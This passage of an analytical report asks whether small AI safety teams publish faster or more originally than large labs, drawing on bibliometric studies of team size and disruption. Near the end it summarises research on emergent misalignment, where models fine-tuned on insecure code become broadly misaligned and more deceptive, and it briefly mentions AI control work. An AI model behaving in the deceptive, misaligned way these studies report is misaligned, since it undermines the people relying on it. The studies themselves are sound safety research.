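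The ranking of organisations by number of papers depends on how papers are credited. If each paper counts only for the organisation presumed to have led it, MATS is first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, the Montreal AI institute, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. A reader could accurately quote the first ranking in favour of small outside groups or the second in favour of large laboratories.

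The rule favoured the fellowships. A company was credited with a paper only if its own authors had led the work, so a paper by university researchers with one DeepMind co-author did not count for DeepMind. A fellowship could be credited even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments. The analysts said that they had been deliberately lax in crediting non-corporate organisations, and that this had raised Mila's total.

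*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) instead splits credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. The study covered 1,178 safety and reliability papers by five large companies and six American universities, and dividing credit this way shrank its sample by about two-fifths.

Suppose five fellows, two academics and one mentor from DeepMind write a paper together. Under the lead-organisation rule, the fellowship gets credit for one paper and DeepMind for none. If every affiliation counts, DeepMind gets credit for a whole paper, and if the authors share the credit equally, it gets an eighth.

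None of the three rules measures team size. The success of MATS is not clearly a success for small teams, because the programme is larger than many safety organisations. MATS's *Summer 2026* page announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for one summer. Its project groups must still be small, since there is little more than one fellow per mentor on average. Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the papers also draw on the time, ideas and judgement of staff at the largest developers.

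Conference papers are also only part of what the field produces. Much safety work appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports or blog posts. MATS is credited with 48 conference papers but claims more than 215 publications over four years. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, accounted for only nine of the 2,328 conference papers, so a control team judged by conference papers alone would seem to have done almost nothing.

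Counts based on public papers miss more of the work of large laboratories than of small groups. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large open database of research, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected them from the company's website. They also pointed to evidence that companies increasingly keep research findings internal and tie their research teams closely to product teams. An earlier count of the companies' safety papers missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to a reader who knew that work. The count was based on searches for certain words in titles and on papers linked from the companies' own sites, and most of the missing items had neither the words nor the links.

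When a large laboratory solves a problem and doesn't disclose it, its visible output falls but its staff list doesn't, so the team looks slower than it is. Forgotten failures also bias the comparison toward small teams, by making them look faster than they are. Researchers who study publications have tried to correct for unpublished projects, but the safety field hasn't recorded enough of them to make such a correction.

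### Who gets into small teams

Selection starts before anyone joins a team. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers, or roughly one applicant in 18. Kidd earlier put the acceptance rate at about 15% and said many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers. Completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Candidates who pass the first form may then face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews.

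Funders have also become more selective, or have received weaker applications. Excluding applications it rejected at a glance, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54% in late 2021 and 24% in the 11 months to March 2024. The fund has also described hypothetical applicants who would fall at or just below its threshold, one of whom has published in major journals and tested large language models extensively for safety. If that applicant is borderline, the people the fund supports are a strong group and would probably have done good work in a team of any size.

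Managers also select on things that don't appear in a CV. In the spring 2019 round, one manager recommended three independent researchers partly because he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with them. He disclosed that he had once founded a software company with one of the three. For other grants in that round, managers relied on the opinions of researchers they trusted. This may be a sensible way to find good people, since an acquaintance knows more than a form can show, but it also means that grant recipients differ from people without grants in ways an outside analyst cannot see.

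The MATS fellowship compared what it knew about fellows when they applied with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the later ratings. Part of the reason is that all the fellows had already passed the selection, so they differed less than the applicants had. The ratings are also imprecise, because mentors seem to form one general impression of a fellow and apply it to every question. Still, an analyst who compared small and large teams and adjusted for education, publications and test scores would probably miss much of the difference in ability.

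Evidence about founders comes mostly from single cases, such as Sutskever's move from OpenAI to his own company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is a former MATS fellow and has said that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. A founder like him has passed a hard selection before hiring anyone, and the ability this reflects confounds any comparison by team size.

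Selection doesn't always favour small teams. Of the 36 MATS fellows who finished their extension in 2024, a third were pursuing independent research five months later and only 6% were working at technical safety organisations. Some of the independent researchers no doubt wanted the freedom. Others may have been working alone because no organisation had hired them, and Kidd has described independent research as a worse option for many of the people MATS rejects. If strong founders start groups of four while some researchers work alone because they have no job offer, selection would make groups of four look better than they are and solo researchers look worse.

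### Missing headcounts and missing starters

Measuring output per head requires a list of the people who did the work as well as a list of results. The best estimate of the field's size, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, put technical safety research at about 600 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. These totals cover only the organisations the analyst could find. A reader thought that dozens were missing and named some, which the analyst said he had never come across. Small, new and short-lived groups are the easiest to overlook, and they are the groups that a study of small teams most needs to include.

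The available headcounts don't cover the same people as the paper counts. A commenter guessed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. DeepMind's 107 conference papers include some by staff who have never belonged to that team, and some on which one DeepMind author advised seven outsiders, so dividing 107 by 40 would be a mistake. The mismatch is worse across the whole field. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the conference analysts could obtain, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list. Most of the rest came from researchers whom no survey of safety organisations would include.

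Output per head can at least be estimated for MATS, which reported having trained more than 450 researchers by the time of its call for summer 2026 applicants. That works out to about one conference paper for every nine fellows, or nearly one publication of any kind for every two. These figures leave out the mentors' time. A cohort has almost as many mentors as fellows, so including their time could lower output per head considerably.

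Nobody can make the same calculation for the teams credited with speed. That would require knowing how many groups of each size started in a given year, how many people worked in each and for how long, and what, if anything, each produced. Sempere had a list of who started but no headcounts. MATS has both, but it tracks fellows, not the teams they later join. The conference analysts had thousands of finished papers but no record of projects that never led to one.

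## What studies of published papers find about team size

Nobody has a full record of the safety projects that failed, but databases list authors and references for tens of millions of published papers across science. Researchers have used these databases to test whether small teams do a different kind of work from large ones. In these studies, team size means the number of authors on a paper.

The best-known result is that small teams open new directions while large teams extend existing ones. If so, a funder might prefer small teams for original work even if they are no faster. Other researchers dispute this, largely over how to measure originality and how to compare people who chose their own teams.

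### How the disruption index works

The usual measure is the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. To score a paper, an analyst sorts later papers into three groups. N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The score is

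(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

and runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that people who use the paper tend to ignore the work it came from, as they would if it had replaced that work. A low score means that they cite it along with its sources.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) illustrates the difference between disrupting and developing a field with two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of self-organised criticality, and most later papers that cite it do not cite its references. The other reported the creation of a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted long before, and later papers almost always cite it together with the earlier work. The second paper's senior author won a Nobel Prize for the work, so a low disruption score does not mean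 that a paper is unimportant.

The index also depends on how many references a paper lists. For example, a paper cited by 15 later papers could score differently with a short reference list than with a longer one that adds some well-known works.

| | Short reference list | Long reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Later papers that cite only this paper (N_F) | 10 | 7 |
| Later papers that cite it and a reference (N_B) | 5 | 8 |
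| Later papers that cite only a reference (N_R) | 85 | 185 |
| Disruption index | 0.05 | −0.005 |

The same 15 papers cite the paper in both cases. Three of them also cite one of the works added in the longer reference list, so they move from N_F to N_B. Another 100 papers cite the added works but not this paper, which pushes the score towards zero. The paper goes from slightly disruptive to slightly developing, although its content has not changed.

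### Small teams disrupt, large teams develop

Wu, Wang and Evans published an influential study in *Nature* in 2019. Its 2017 preprint covers about 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, along with American patents and GitHub software projects. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software.

Large teams did better on citations. Ten-author teams were 50% more likely to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but these papers mostly developed ideas that were already prominent. Solo authors were as likely as five-author teams to write a highly cited paper, and 72% more likely to write a paper in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also built on older and less popular work.

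The results for software and patents are less solid than the one for papers. Among the software projects, 69% had the maximum score of 1, so the index barely distinguished most of them. For patents, disruption fell with team size when Wu and colleagues counted citations supplied by applicants, but rose when they counted those added by patent examiners. They preferred the applicants' citations because examiners tend to list competing inventions rather than sources. That choice is sensible, but the result depends heavily on who supplied the citations.

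The pattern held in about 90% of scientific disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The data included only journal articles, so they missed much of the work in those fields. AI safety research also appears mostly at conferences or as preprints, so the finding is least certain in computing, the field closest to AI safety.

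Wu and colleagues also looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government agencies. According to their main text, funded small teams were indistinguishable from large ones in their tendency to develop rather than disrupt. Their supplementary material describes the funded small teams as less disruptive than funded large teams, and much less disruptive than unfunded research in the same journals and years. Wu and colleagues suggested that this may be because reviewers are conservative, applicants write cautious proposals to please them, or a promised plan locks a small team in. Small teams with grants did not show the small-team advantage in disruption, which weakens the study as a reason to fund small teams.

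Wu and colleagues also tested for self-selection by comparing each researcher's small-team papers with their large-team papers. This method, called a model with author fixed effects, removes every difference between authors that stays constant over time.

The analysis covered about two million papers by 88,863 people with Google Scholar profiles. Without adjusting for who wrote each paper, each added author was associated with a fall of 0.00027 in the index. Among papers by the same person, the fall was 0.00018, two thirds as much. Adding 100 variables to describe each paper's topic reduced the fall only to 0.00017. On this evidence, roughly a third of the small-team advantage came from different people doing different kinds of science, and the rest remained when the same person moved between teams.

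### A reversal and a reply

Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli challenged the finding in 2025. Leibel and Bornmann (2025) summarise their argument in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*. Scientists publish more papers each year and put more references in each one, so the total number of citations grows by about 5% a year. This citation inflation lowers disruption scores over time. Teams grew over the same decades, which could make it look as if large teams cause low scores. When Petersen and colleagues controlled for the number of citations and references, disruption rose slightly with team size.

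In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the 2019 study, which Lingfei Wu had led. They pointed out that Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from a paper's first five years. Small teams' work tends to be cited later, so a short window can miss much of its influence.

To test this, Lin and colleagues took papers from six different years and counted citations up to 2020, which gave windows of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 25 years. They used the same regression as Petersen and colleagues and got the same positive result with a five-year window. With windows of ten years or more, the effect was negative again. Papers from different years could differ in other ways, so they also compared a short and a long window for the same 676,831 papers from 2005. The results were nearly identical to those of the first comparison.

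The reply answers the objection about the sign of the effect, but it makes the index almost useless for AI safety at present. The first version of the emergent misalignment paper appeared in February 2025, so a ten-year window will not close until 2035. Disruption scores for recent safety papers would have to use the short window, which Lin and colleagues say makes large teams look better than they are.

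### Three hundred and twenty versions of one regression

Both sides had made reasonable choices and reached opposite conclusions. Leibel and Bornmann responded by running every combination of the disputed choices on one set of papers, a method called multiverse analysis. They used five versions of the index, which differ in how many of a paper's references a later paper must share before it counts towards N_B. They combined these with four citation windows and either included or left out each of citation counts, reference counts, extreme papers and author fixed effects, which gave 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 models.

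The 320 models used a sample of 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005. Disruption fell significantly with team size in 222 of them (69%), rose significantly in 38, and showed no clear effect in the other 60, where significance is statistical. Both earlier findings reappeared in this sample. A model like that of Wu and colleagues gave a negative effect, and one like that of Petersen and colleagues gave a small positive one.

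Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they thought they could not defend. They required author fixed effects, because original people may choose small teams. They also required a control for citation counts, to deal with citation inflation, and a window of at least ten years. They left reference counts optional, because a researcher with a really new idea may have little to cite. A short reference list could therefore be one way a small team's originality shows up. In that case it is a mediator, and they would not want to adjust for it.

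Of the 60 remaining models, 58 had a significant negative effect and none had a significant positive one. The direction of the original finding therefore held, at least on this index, but the effect was tiny. Each extra author lowered the score by 0.0091 standard deviations on average. Going from two authors to seven, which covers more than three quarters of the papers, lowers it by about 5% of a standard deviation, or 8% in the most favourable model. By comparison, the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile of disruptiveness was 30% of a standard deviation.

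A funder who wants disruptive papers would gain about six times as much by finding an author at the 90th percentile rather than the median as by choosing teams of two over teams of seven. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally in practice. Wu and colleagues do not seem to have measured a much bigger effect. In Leibel and Bornmann's sample, a standard deviation of the basic index is about 0.014, so an effect of 0.0091 standard deviations per author is roughly 0.00012, compared with 0.00018 in Wu and colleagues' within-person estimate. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the disagreement is about whether an effect of this size should influence policy.

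Leibel and Bornmann's sample is also limited. To avoid errors from missing references, they kept only papers whose references were all in their database, about 2% of the papers from those years. Biology and medicine make up four fifths of the final sample, and engineering makes up about 1%. Leibel and Bornmann also assumed that the index measures disruption, which other researchers doubt.

### When self-selection hides an effect

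Author fixed effects changed the results more than almost any other choice, making the estimated effect of each extra author more negative by 0.0075 standard deviations on average. This increase in the small-team advantage is surprising, because if original people gather in small teams, comparing people with themselves should shrink it.

For example, suppose Ana usually works in small teams and Ben in larger ones, and that both write papers that lose one point of originality for every person added to the team.

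| | Team of 2 | Team of 4 | Team of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 4 | 2 | – |
| Ben's score | – | 5 | 3 |

A line through all four scores falls by only a quarter of a point per extra person, because Ben is more original than Ana and works in larger teams. Comparing each researcher's scores only with their own gives the full drop of one point. If Ana were the more original, scoring 7 and 5 to Ben's 2 and 0, the line would fall by 1.75 points per person, and the same comparison would reduce that to one. So an effect that gets stronger when researchers are compared with themselves suggests that the people who usually work in small teams were not the more disruptive ones.

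This is weak evidence against a simple version of the self-selection explanation. The fixed-effects models count a paper once for each of its authors who has another paper in the sample, so the 108,322 papers became 403,322 entries. A seven-author paper can count seven times, but a two-author paper only twice. Some of the change could come from this extra weight on large teams rather than from removing differences between people. The repeated entries also make the estimates look more precise than they are, as Leibel and Bornmann acknowledge.

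In Wu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the effect shrank by a third after the adjustment. The two studies used different people, periods and controls, and neither is obviously better on this point. Selection seems to have exaggerated the small-team advantage in Wu and colleagues' sample and may have hidden part of it in the other, but it did not account for the whole effect on disruption in either. These results do not settle how selection affects speed, because strong researchers could choose small teams for reasons unrelated to how disruptive their papers are.

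### A different measure and the opposite sign

Huang and Xie criticised the index itself in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026). They analysed 47 million papers from OpenAlex and argued that the small-team advantage comes largely from differences in reference list length, the problem in the worked example above. Larger teams tend to cite more papers, which lowers their score.

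They tested this in two ways. First, they shuffled which papers cite which, while keeping each paper's number of citations and references almost unchanged. Shuffling removes any information about disruption, yet the index still fell with longer reference lists, by about 85% as much as before. Second, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lengths of their reference lists were distributed like those of solo-authored papers, then recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size at every citation window from two years to thirty, which also answers Lin and colleagues' point about short windows.

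The explanation based on reference lists has a gap, though. In the 2000s, solo papers listed 32.9 references on average, more than papers with any number of authors from two to nine. Only papers with ten or more authors listed more, at 34.8. The solo average could still include many papers with very short lists, which get the highest scores. Even so, longer lists explain the low scores of very large teams better than they explain a difference in scores between teams of two and seven. Pooling papers from different decades may also have mixed the effect of team size with the growth of both teams and reference lists over time.

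In addition to the deletion test, Huang and Xie built a measure that applies the same formula to a paper and one of its references at a time, then averages the results. A long reference list therefore no longer automatically lowers a paper's score. The average score rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors, and it rose in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. A caption in their supplementary material gives the rise as 0.019, which does not match the 0.06 in the main text. The standard deviation across papers is about 0.15, so the rise is between an eighth and two fifths of that.

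They tested both measures on six lists of celebrated papers, including work that won Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and Lasker Awards. The new measure scored a randomly chosen celebrated paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, and the standard index did so 26% to 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%. On computer science papers that had won awards for lasting influence, the standard index's rate was 55%, which is another reason to doubt that it can identify original work in the field nearest to AI safety.

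The new measure may achieve this partly by rewarding papers for being popular. Suppose that 200 papers cite one of a paper's references but not the paper itself, and that a tenth of the papers citing the paper also cite the reference. If 10 papers cite the paper, its score is (9 − 1)/210, or 0.04. If 1,000 papers cite it, its score is (900 − 100)/1,200, or 0.67, although the same share of them cite the reference. Prize-winning papers are usually highly cited, and so are the papers of large teams. Huang and Xie showed that reference counts alone could not pick out the celebrated papers, but a similar check on citation counts would be more relevant. Until someone does that check, the rise with team size could mean that large teams are more disruptive or only that more people cite them.

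They do not claim that adding authors causes disruption. They list topic choice, resources and selection into collaboration among the possible reasons for the pattern. They also had to leave out uncited papers, which mostly come from small teams. In their data, 39.0% of solo papers had no citations, compared with 24.7% of two-author papers and 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Some of the uncited solo papers are probably editorials and comments. But a study that keeps only cited papers, as the studies by Huang and Xie and by Wu and colleagues did, describes only the small teams whose work was cited.

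### Economists and their unpublished projects

Projects that never became papers are a more serious problem than uncited papers, which are at least visible. The grant records showed this survivorship bias, and Xu (2025) tries to correct for it in *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links*. The study covers economists who had written both alone and with one co-author. Economics suits this study because its papers usually list authors alphabetically, which makes it reasonable to treat co-authors as equal contributors.

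Xu's data include 25,047 joint papers and 50,094 solo papers by 15,875 economists between 1997 and 2020. Xu matches each joint paper with one solo paper by each of its two authors, from about the same time where possible, and measures a paper's quality by its journal's impact factor in the year of publication. Xu assumes that a joint paper is worth λ times the sum of what the two would achieve alone. If they are equally able, the joint paper is worth 2λ solo papers, which is one at λ = 0.5 and two at λ = 1.

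The ordinary estimate of λ was 0.584, so a joint paper was about 17% better than a solo one. Correcting for unpublished projects raised λ to 0.651 and the gain to 30%. The 90% confidence intervals, 0.580 to 0.590 for the ordinary estimate and 0.584 to 0.718 for the corrected one, overlap slightly. Under the corrected interval, the true gain could be anywhere from about 17% to 44%.

Correcting for unpublished failures increases the estimated advantage of pairs, because more solo projects are rejected, which raises the average quality of those that are published. Suppose solo projects have an average quality of 2 and joint projects an average of 4, and luck adds −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability. Journals reject anything below zero. The solo projects come out at −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the first is rejected, so the published ones average 3. The joint projects come out at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and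 all are published, so they average 4. The true advantage of pairs is 100%, but their advantage among published papers is only 33%.

No one can observe the unpublished projects, so Xu infers them from the shape of the published data, assuming that luck follows a normal distribution. In simulations with a true λ of 0.70, the ordinary method estimated about 0.63 regardless of the number of projects, while the corrected method came close to 0.70 except in the smallest networks. A separate test rejected the idea that the record was complete, but only narrowly (p = 0.038), and the rejection could instead mean that the formula for joint work is wrong. Other studies, using other measures, report results ranging from a loss of up to 20% for co-authorship among economists to a median gain of 105% across fields. The exact gain from pairing is therefore uncertain, but wherever solo projects and tiny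 teams fall below the threshold for publication more often than larger groups, comparisons of published work will make them look better than they are.

### The same person in different teams

The within-person comparison is the best tool in this literature for separating the effect of team size from that of talent. For an AI safety researcher who has worked in both a large laboratory and a group of four, it would compare her output in the two places. This controls for traits that stay constant, such as ability or taste in problems, but usually not for her reasons for changing teams, since those rarely stay the same.

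A researcher's small-team and large-team papers can differ because the ideas behind them differ. She might test an odd idea in a month with one friend, but need a dozen people for a project with large training runs. The odd idea is more likely to be disruptive whatever the size of the team, so comparing the two papers would credit team size with a difference that came from the ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their topic controls, which are based on the words of a title and abstract, may miss detailed differences between projects. The controls help a little, but two papers on the same topic can still differ in how risky the question was.

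Timing can also make small teams look faster than they are. Suppose a researcher spends three years in a large laboratory learning how to train models, then leaves with a half-developed idea and publishes it with three colleagues six months later. Her record would show a slow period in a large team and a fast one in a small team, though part of the speed would come from the skill and the idea she brought with her. Career stage also matters, since people who gain a reputation can choose their teams more freely.

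When a researcher moves between teams, her colleagues also change. A fixed effect for her controls for her ability but not theirs. If strong researchers mostly choose each other when they form a small group, she will have better colleagues there, and their talent will look like an effect of team size. Xu's design handles this better because it compares the joint paper with earlier or later solo work by both authors. That is practical for pairs of economists but much harder for teams of eight in a field where few people publish alone.

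The comparison also can't use researchers who never change team size; someone who has always worked in groups of four provides no evidence of what she would do in a group of forty. The estimate therefore describes people who move between team sizes, who may be unusually adaptable or may have been unusually unhappy where they were. Leibel and Bornmann would add working conditions as another possible explanation, since small teams might do well because they are in countries or institutions that support risky research. Assigning people to teams at random would remove all these problems. Some experiments have done that, but with much simpler tasks than research.

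### Papers are not hours

None of these studies measures research speed or output per head. Each compares finished papers by disruption score, citations or journal standing. A database does not record how many hours each author worked, how long the project took or how many projects the same people abandoned.

The author list is also a rough guide to the team. In *Do more heads imply better performance?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used statements of who did what from more than 140,000 papers in PLOS journals. In one three-author paper, on how a wandering spider finds its way home, one author conceived and performed the experiments, two analysed the data, and all three wrote the paper. It counts as a team of three, but one person did most of the experimental work. Zhao and colleagues found that teams in which a larger share of members conceived the research tended to produce less disruptive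 papers, and an author count does not show that share.

Missing data on hours matter more, because they can reverse a conclusion about productivity. Xu's corrected estimate is that a joint paper is worth 1.3 solo papers. If two co-authors each spend as long on it as on a solo paper, they produce 1.3 papers' worth of work in the time they could have written two, and output per head falls by 35%. If each spends half as long, output per head rises by 30%. The break-even point is about 65% of the time a solo paper takes, and impact factors don't show whether the economists spent more or less than that.

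The same problem affects highly cited papers. A ten-author paper may be 50% more likely than a solo paper to be highly cited, but if every paper took each author the same time, ten people working alone would write ten papers while the team wrote one. They would produce nearly seven times as many highly cited papers as the team. The team produces more highly cited papers per hour of work only if each member spends less than 15% of the time that a solo author does. Many members of large collaborations probably spend less than that.

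These studies contain little evidence about time, and what they have concerns the period after publication. Papers by large teams got attention almost at once, while papers by one or two authors were much more likely to go years before their main burst of citations. Wu and colleagues measured this delay with a "sleeping beauty" score, which was about four times as high for papers by one or two authors as for papers by ten. This does not show that small teams work slowly, because the score measures time from publication, not from the start of the project. But for a safety team that wants a developer to adopt its method this year, the time others take to use a result can matter as much as the time it took to produce.

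## Whether easy early problems explain fast results

The citation studies pool papers from subfields of every age, and a subfield's age may matter as much as the number of authors. In a new subfield, nobody has run the obvious experiments, and a few people with modest equipment can often run them. Later papers cite the first results because there is little else on the topic to cite. Teams are also small because few people have joined the subfield yet. Small teams and quick, visible results would then occur together even if team size had no effect on speed.

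Suppose that anyone in a new subfield gets three results a year and anyone in an old one gets one, whatever the size of their team.

| | People in new subfields | People in old subfields | Results a year | Results per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teams | 80 | 20 | 260 | 2.6 |
| Large teams | 20 | 80 | 140 | 1.4 |

People in small teams appear almost twice as productive, but field age confounds the comparison. The difference arises only because more of them work in new subfields, where results come easily. A laboratory head could triple the output of staff in an old subfield by moving them to a new one, but would gain nothing by splitting them into groups of four.

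The argument combines a claim about credit with a claim about ease, and researchers have measured the credit far better than the ease.

### Credit for coming first

The physicist Mark Newman tested how much credit early papers get. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, started from a model in which each new paper cites m earlier ones. The chance that it cites a particular paper is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations that paper already has and r is a constant that gives uncited papers a chance. The content of the papers plays no part. If t is a paper's place in the sequence, from 0 for the first to 1 for the latest, its average number of citations is

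r(t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1), where α = 2 + r/m.

For papers on the theory of networks, the best fit was r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With those values, the expected number of citations is about 227 for a paper 1% of the way through the sequence, about 32 for one 10% of the way through, and about 5 for one at the halfway point.

The real citations looked similar. Newman's data covered 2,407 papers from the ten years to June 2008. The earliest tenth averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26 and the last tenth 0.08. The newest papers had little time to collect citations, but the second tenth came out only a little later than the first, so extra time can't explain most of the fourfold gap between them.

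But Newman chose a field that had already taken off, and built the data set from five early, well-cited papers and the papers that cited them. One of the five had 2,623 citations, which adds about 11 to the average for the first tenth, so the gap doesn't depend on it. However, a topic that five groups started and nobody else joined could not have produced such a data set, and its first papers would have had hardly any citations.

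The advantage also varied between fields. Papers on "strange matter", a topic in particle physics, showed it over 24 years. Papers on adult neural stem cells did not, and Newman concluded that this work was really part of a larger field that already had plenty of papers to cite, rather than the start of a new one.

*First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) comes closer to holding content constant by pairing similar physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman. The earlier paper in a pair tended to have more citations, though some of that difference could come from the extra years it had to collect them.

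Newman suggested comparing each paper's citations with the average for papers in the same field from about the same date, a correction that would work well for judging small safety teams. By this measure, a 2006 paper with only 63 citations scored 7.2 standard deviations above its average, while the one with 2,623 scored 7.1. Several late papers were cited far more than the model predicted, so content does matter. If a small team's papers are cited more than others from the same subfield and the same months, an early start can't explain the difference.

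### Crowded fields and growing teams

The number of papers in a field seems to affect what happens to each one. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They scored papers with the disruption index, whose reliability researchers dispute, and fitted curves showing how scores changed with the number of papers a field published that year.

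| Papers in the field that year | Papers with a positive disruption score | Papers in the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" proposes two reasons why new ideas have trouble spreading in large fields. Readers with too much to read fall back on famous papers, so authors tie their own work to those papers to get published. New ideas also arrive so fast that they crowd each other out before any can spread. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking in fields of 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 in fields of 100,000.

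Young safety subfields are small. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum analysis of 323 events in the field's history, estimates that papers on interpretability rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. If the pattern Chu and Evans found carried over, about half the papers in such a subfield would count as disruptive, whoever wrote them. But Chu and Evans studied whole subjects such as applied physics and could not classify papers more finely. Safety researchers also read the much larger machine learning literature, and it isn't obvious whether their field is the subfield or all of machine learning.

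One of their results goes against the argument. Among papers published in 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1%, the median time to get there was nine years in a field of 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field of 100,000. A good paper in a small field was more likely to become highly cited, but it took longer. Young safety subfields seem to be an exception, perhaps because their readers are already connected through forums and preprints.

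The passage of time could also produce these patterns. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe how a new field might try various directions until it settled on a few productive papers, which would attract more researchers and collect most of the citations. They found an effect of field size beyond that of time, but could not rule out this explanation.

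Team size does grow as fields age. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) studied 72 research fields using preprints posted up to 2018. They fitted a rise-and-fall curve to each field's share of all preprints and divided it into five stages to compare fields with different lifespans. Papers averaged 2 authors in the creation stage and 4.5 in late decay. Citations peaked in the second stage, adoption, before fields were most popular. Small teams and high citations therefore overlap in time, as the argument requires.

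However, a field's late papers are also more recent than its early ones, and papers have gained authors over the decades. *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science* (2014) found persistent growth across six data sets, and calculated that if the trend at the journal *Cell* continued, its papers would average about 34 authors by 2050. Singh and colleagues compared their results with a baseline in which they shuffled dates among papers in the same field. That comparison shows that authorship changed over a field's life, but it can't separate the effect of the field's age from that of the calendar year. To do that, researchers could check whether, among papers from a single year, those in new fields had fewer authors.

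A field's headcount may matter more than its age. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) examined nine fields. Two of them, nanotechnology and sustainability science, gained new authors at different rates, but in both the number of co-author links followed a simple mathematical relation to the number of authors. That fits the idea that teams are small partly because there are few people to work with, although co-author links don't measure the number of authors per paper.

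### Emergent misalignment from 2025 to 2026

The AI safety subfield that studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general, has a clear starting date. The eight-author paper on the effect came out in February 2025. The experiment needed little equipment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the bad behaviour did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

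*Re-Emergent Misalignment* followed in July 2025, five months after the original. Other groups had published follow-ups by the end of the year, one of which found no effect from insecure code in the model Qwen3-32B. The experiments had grown by May 2026, when *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reported training models from four families, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on both secure and insecure code. It used two random seeds for each model to check that a result was not a fluke of one training run. The original finding held up in OpenAI's GPT-4o, where misalignment rose on all six benchmarks and by 23.1 percentage points on deception, but the effect was uncommon across the other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, published the same month, found lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in all four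 models it tested.

The first result came from a fairly simple experiment, and fifteen months later researchers were still working out which models show the effect. This fits the claim that early problems are easier, but the author counts fit it less well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, June 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how it would behave afterwards. Whether such prediction is possible is a harder question than whether the effect exists, yet the paper had four authors, half as many as the original. Two papers can't establish a trend, but these two don't show the growth in team size that Singh and colleagues found elsewhere.

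Teams may be able to stay small as their experiments grow partly because they can rent computing that researchers once had to own and run themselves. The experiments in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used OpenAI's training service for its GPT models and a hosted service called Tinker for the others, including one with 397 billion parameters.

The first team will probably keep its advantage in citations, because papers that reuse its materials have to cite it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, for example, reuses both the original training data and the eight original test questions. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* places the finding within existing research on the limits of alignment. If the subfield is only a branch of that research, as with adult neural stem cells, the advantage should be smaller.

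Emergent misalignment is also an easy example to pick because people followed it up. Other groups surely published odd findings in early 2025 that nobody pursued, and those never became known as subfields. Survivorship bias applies to topics as well as teams, and it makes new topics look easier than they are.

A new subfield can be hard from the start. One example is agent foundations, the attempt to describe an ideal agent mathematically, which *A Genealogy of AI Safety* dates to 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to formal mathematics. The subfield was young and had few people, but its recorded events became less frequent after 2021, and the institute moved to communications and policy in 2024 without having solved the problem.

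### Waiting for a model or for an idea

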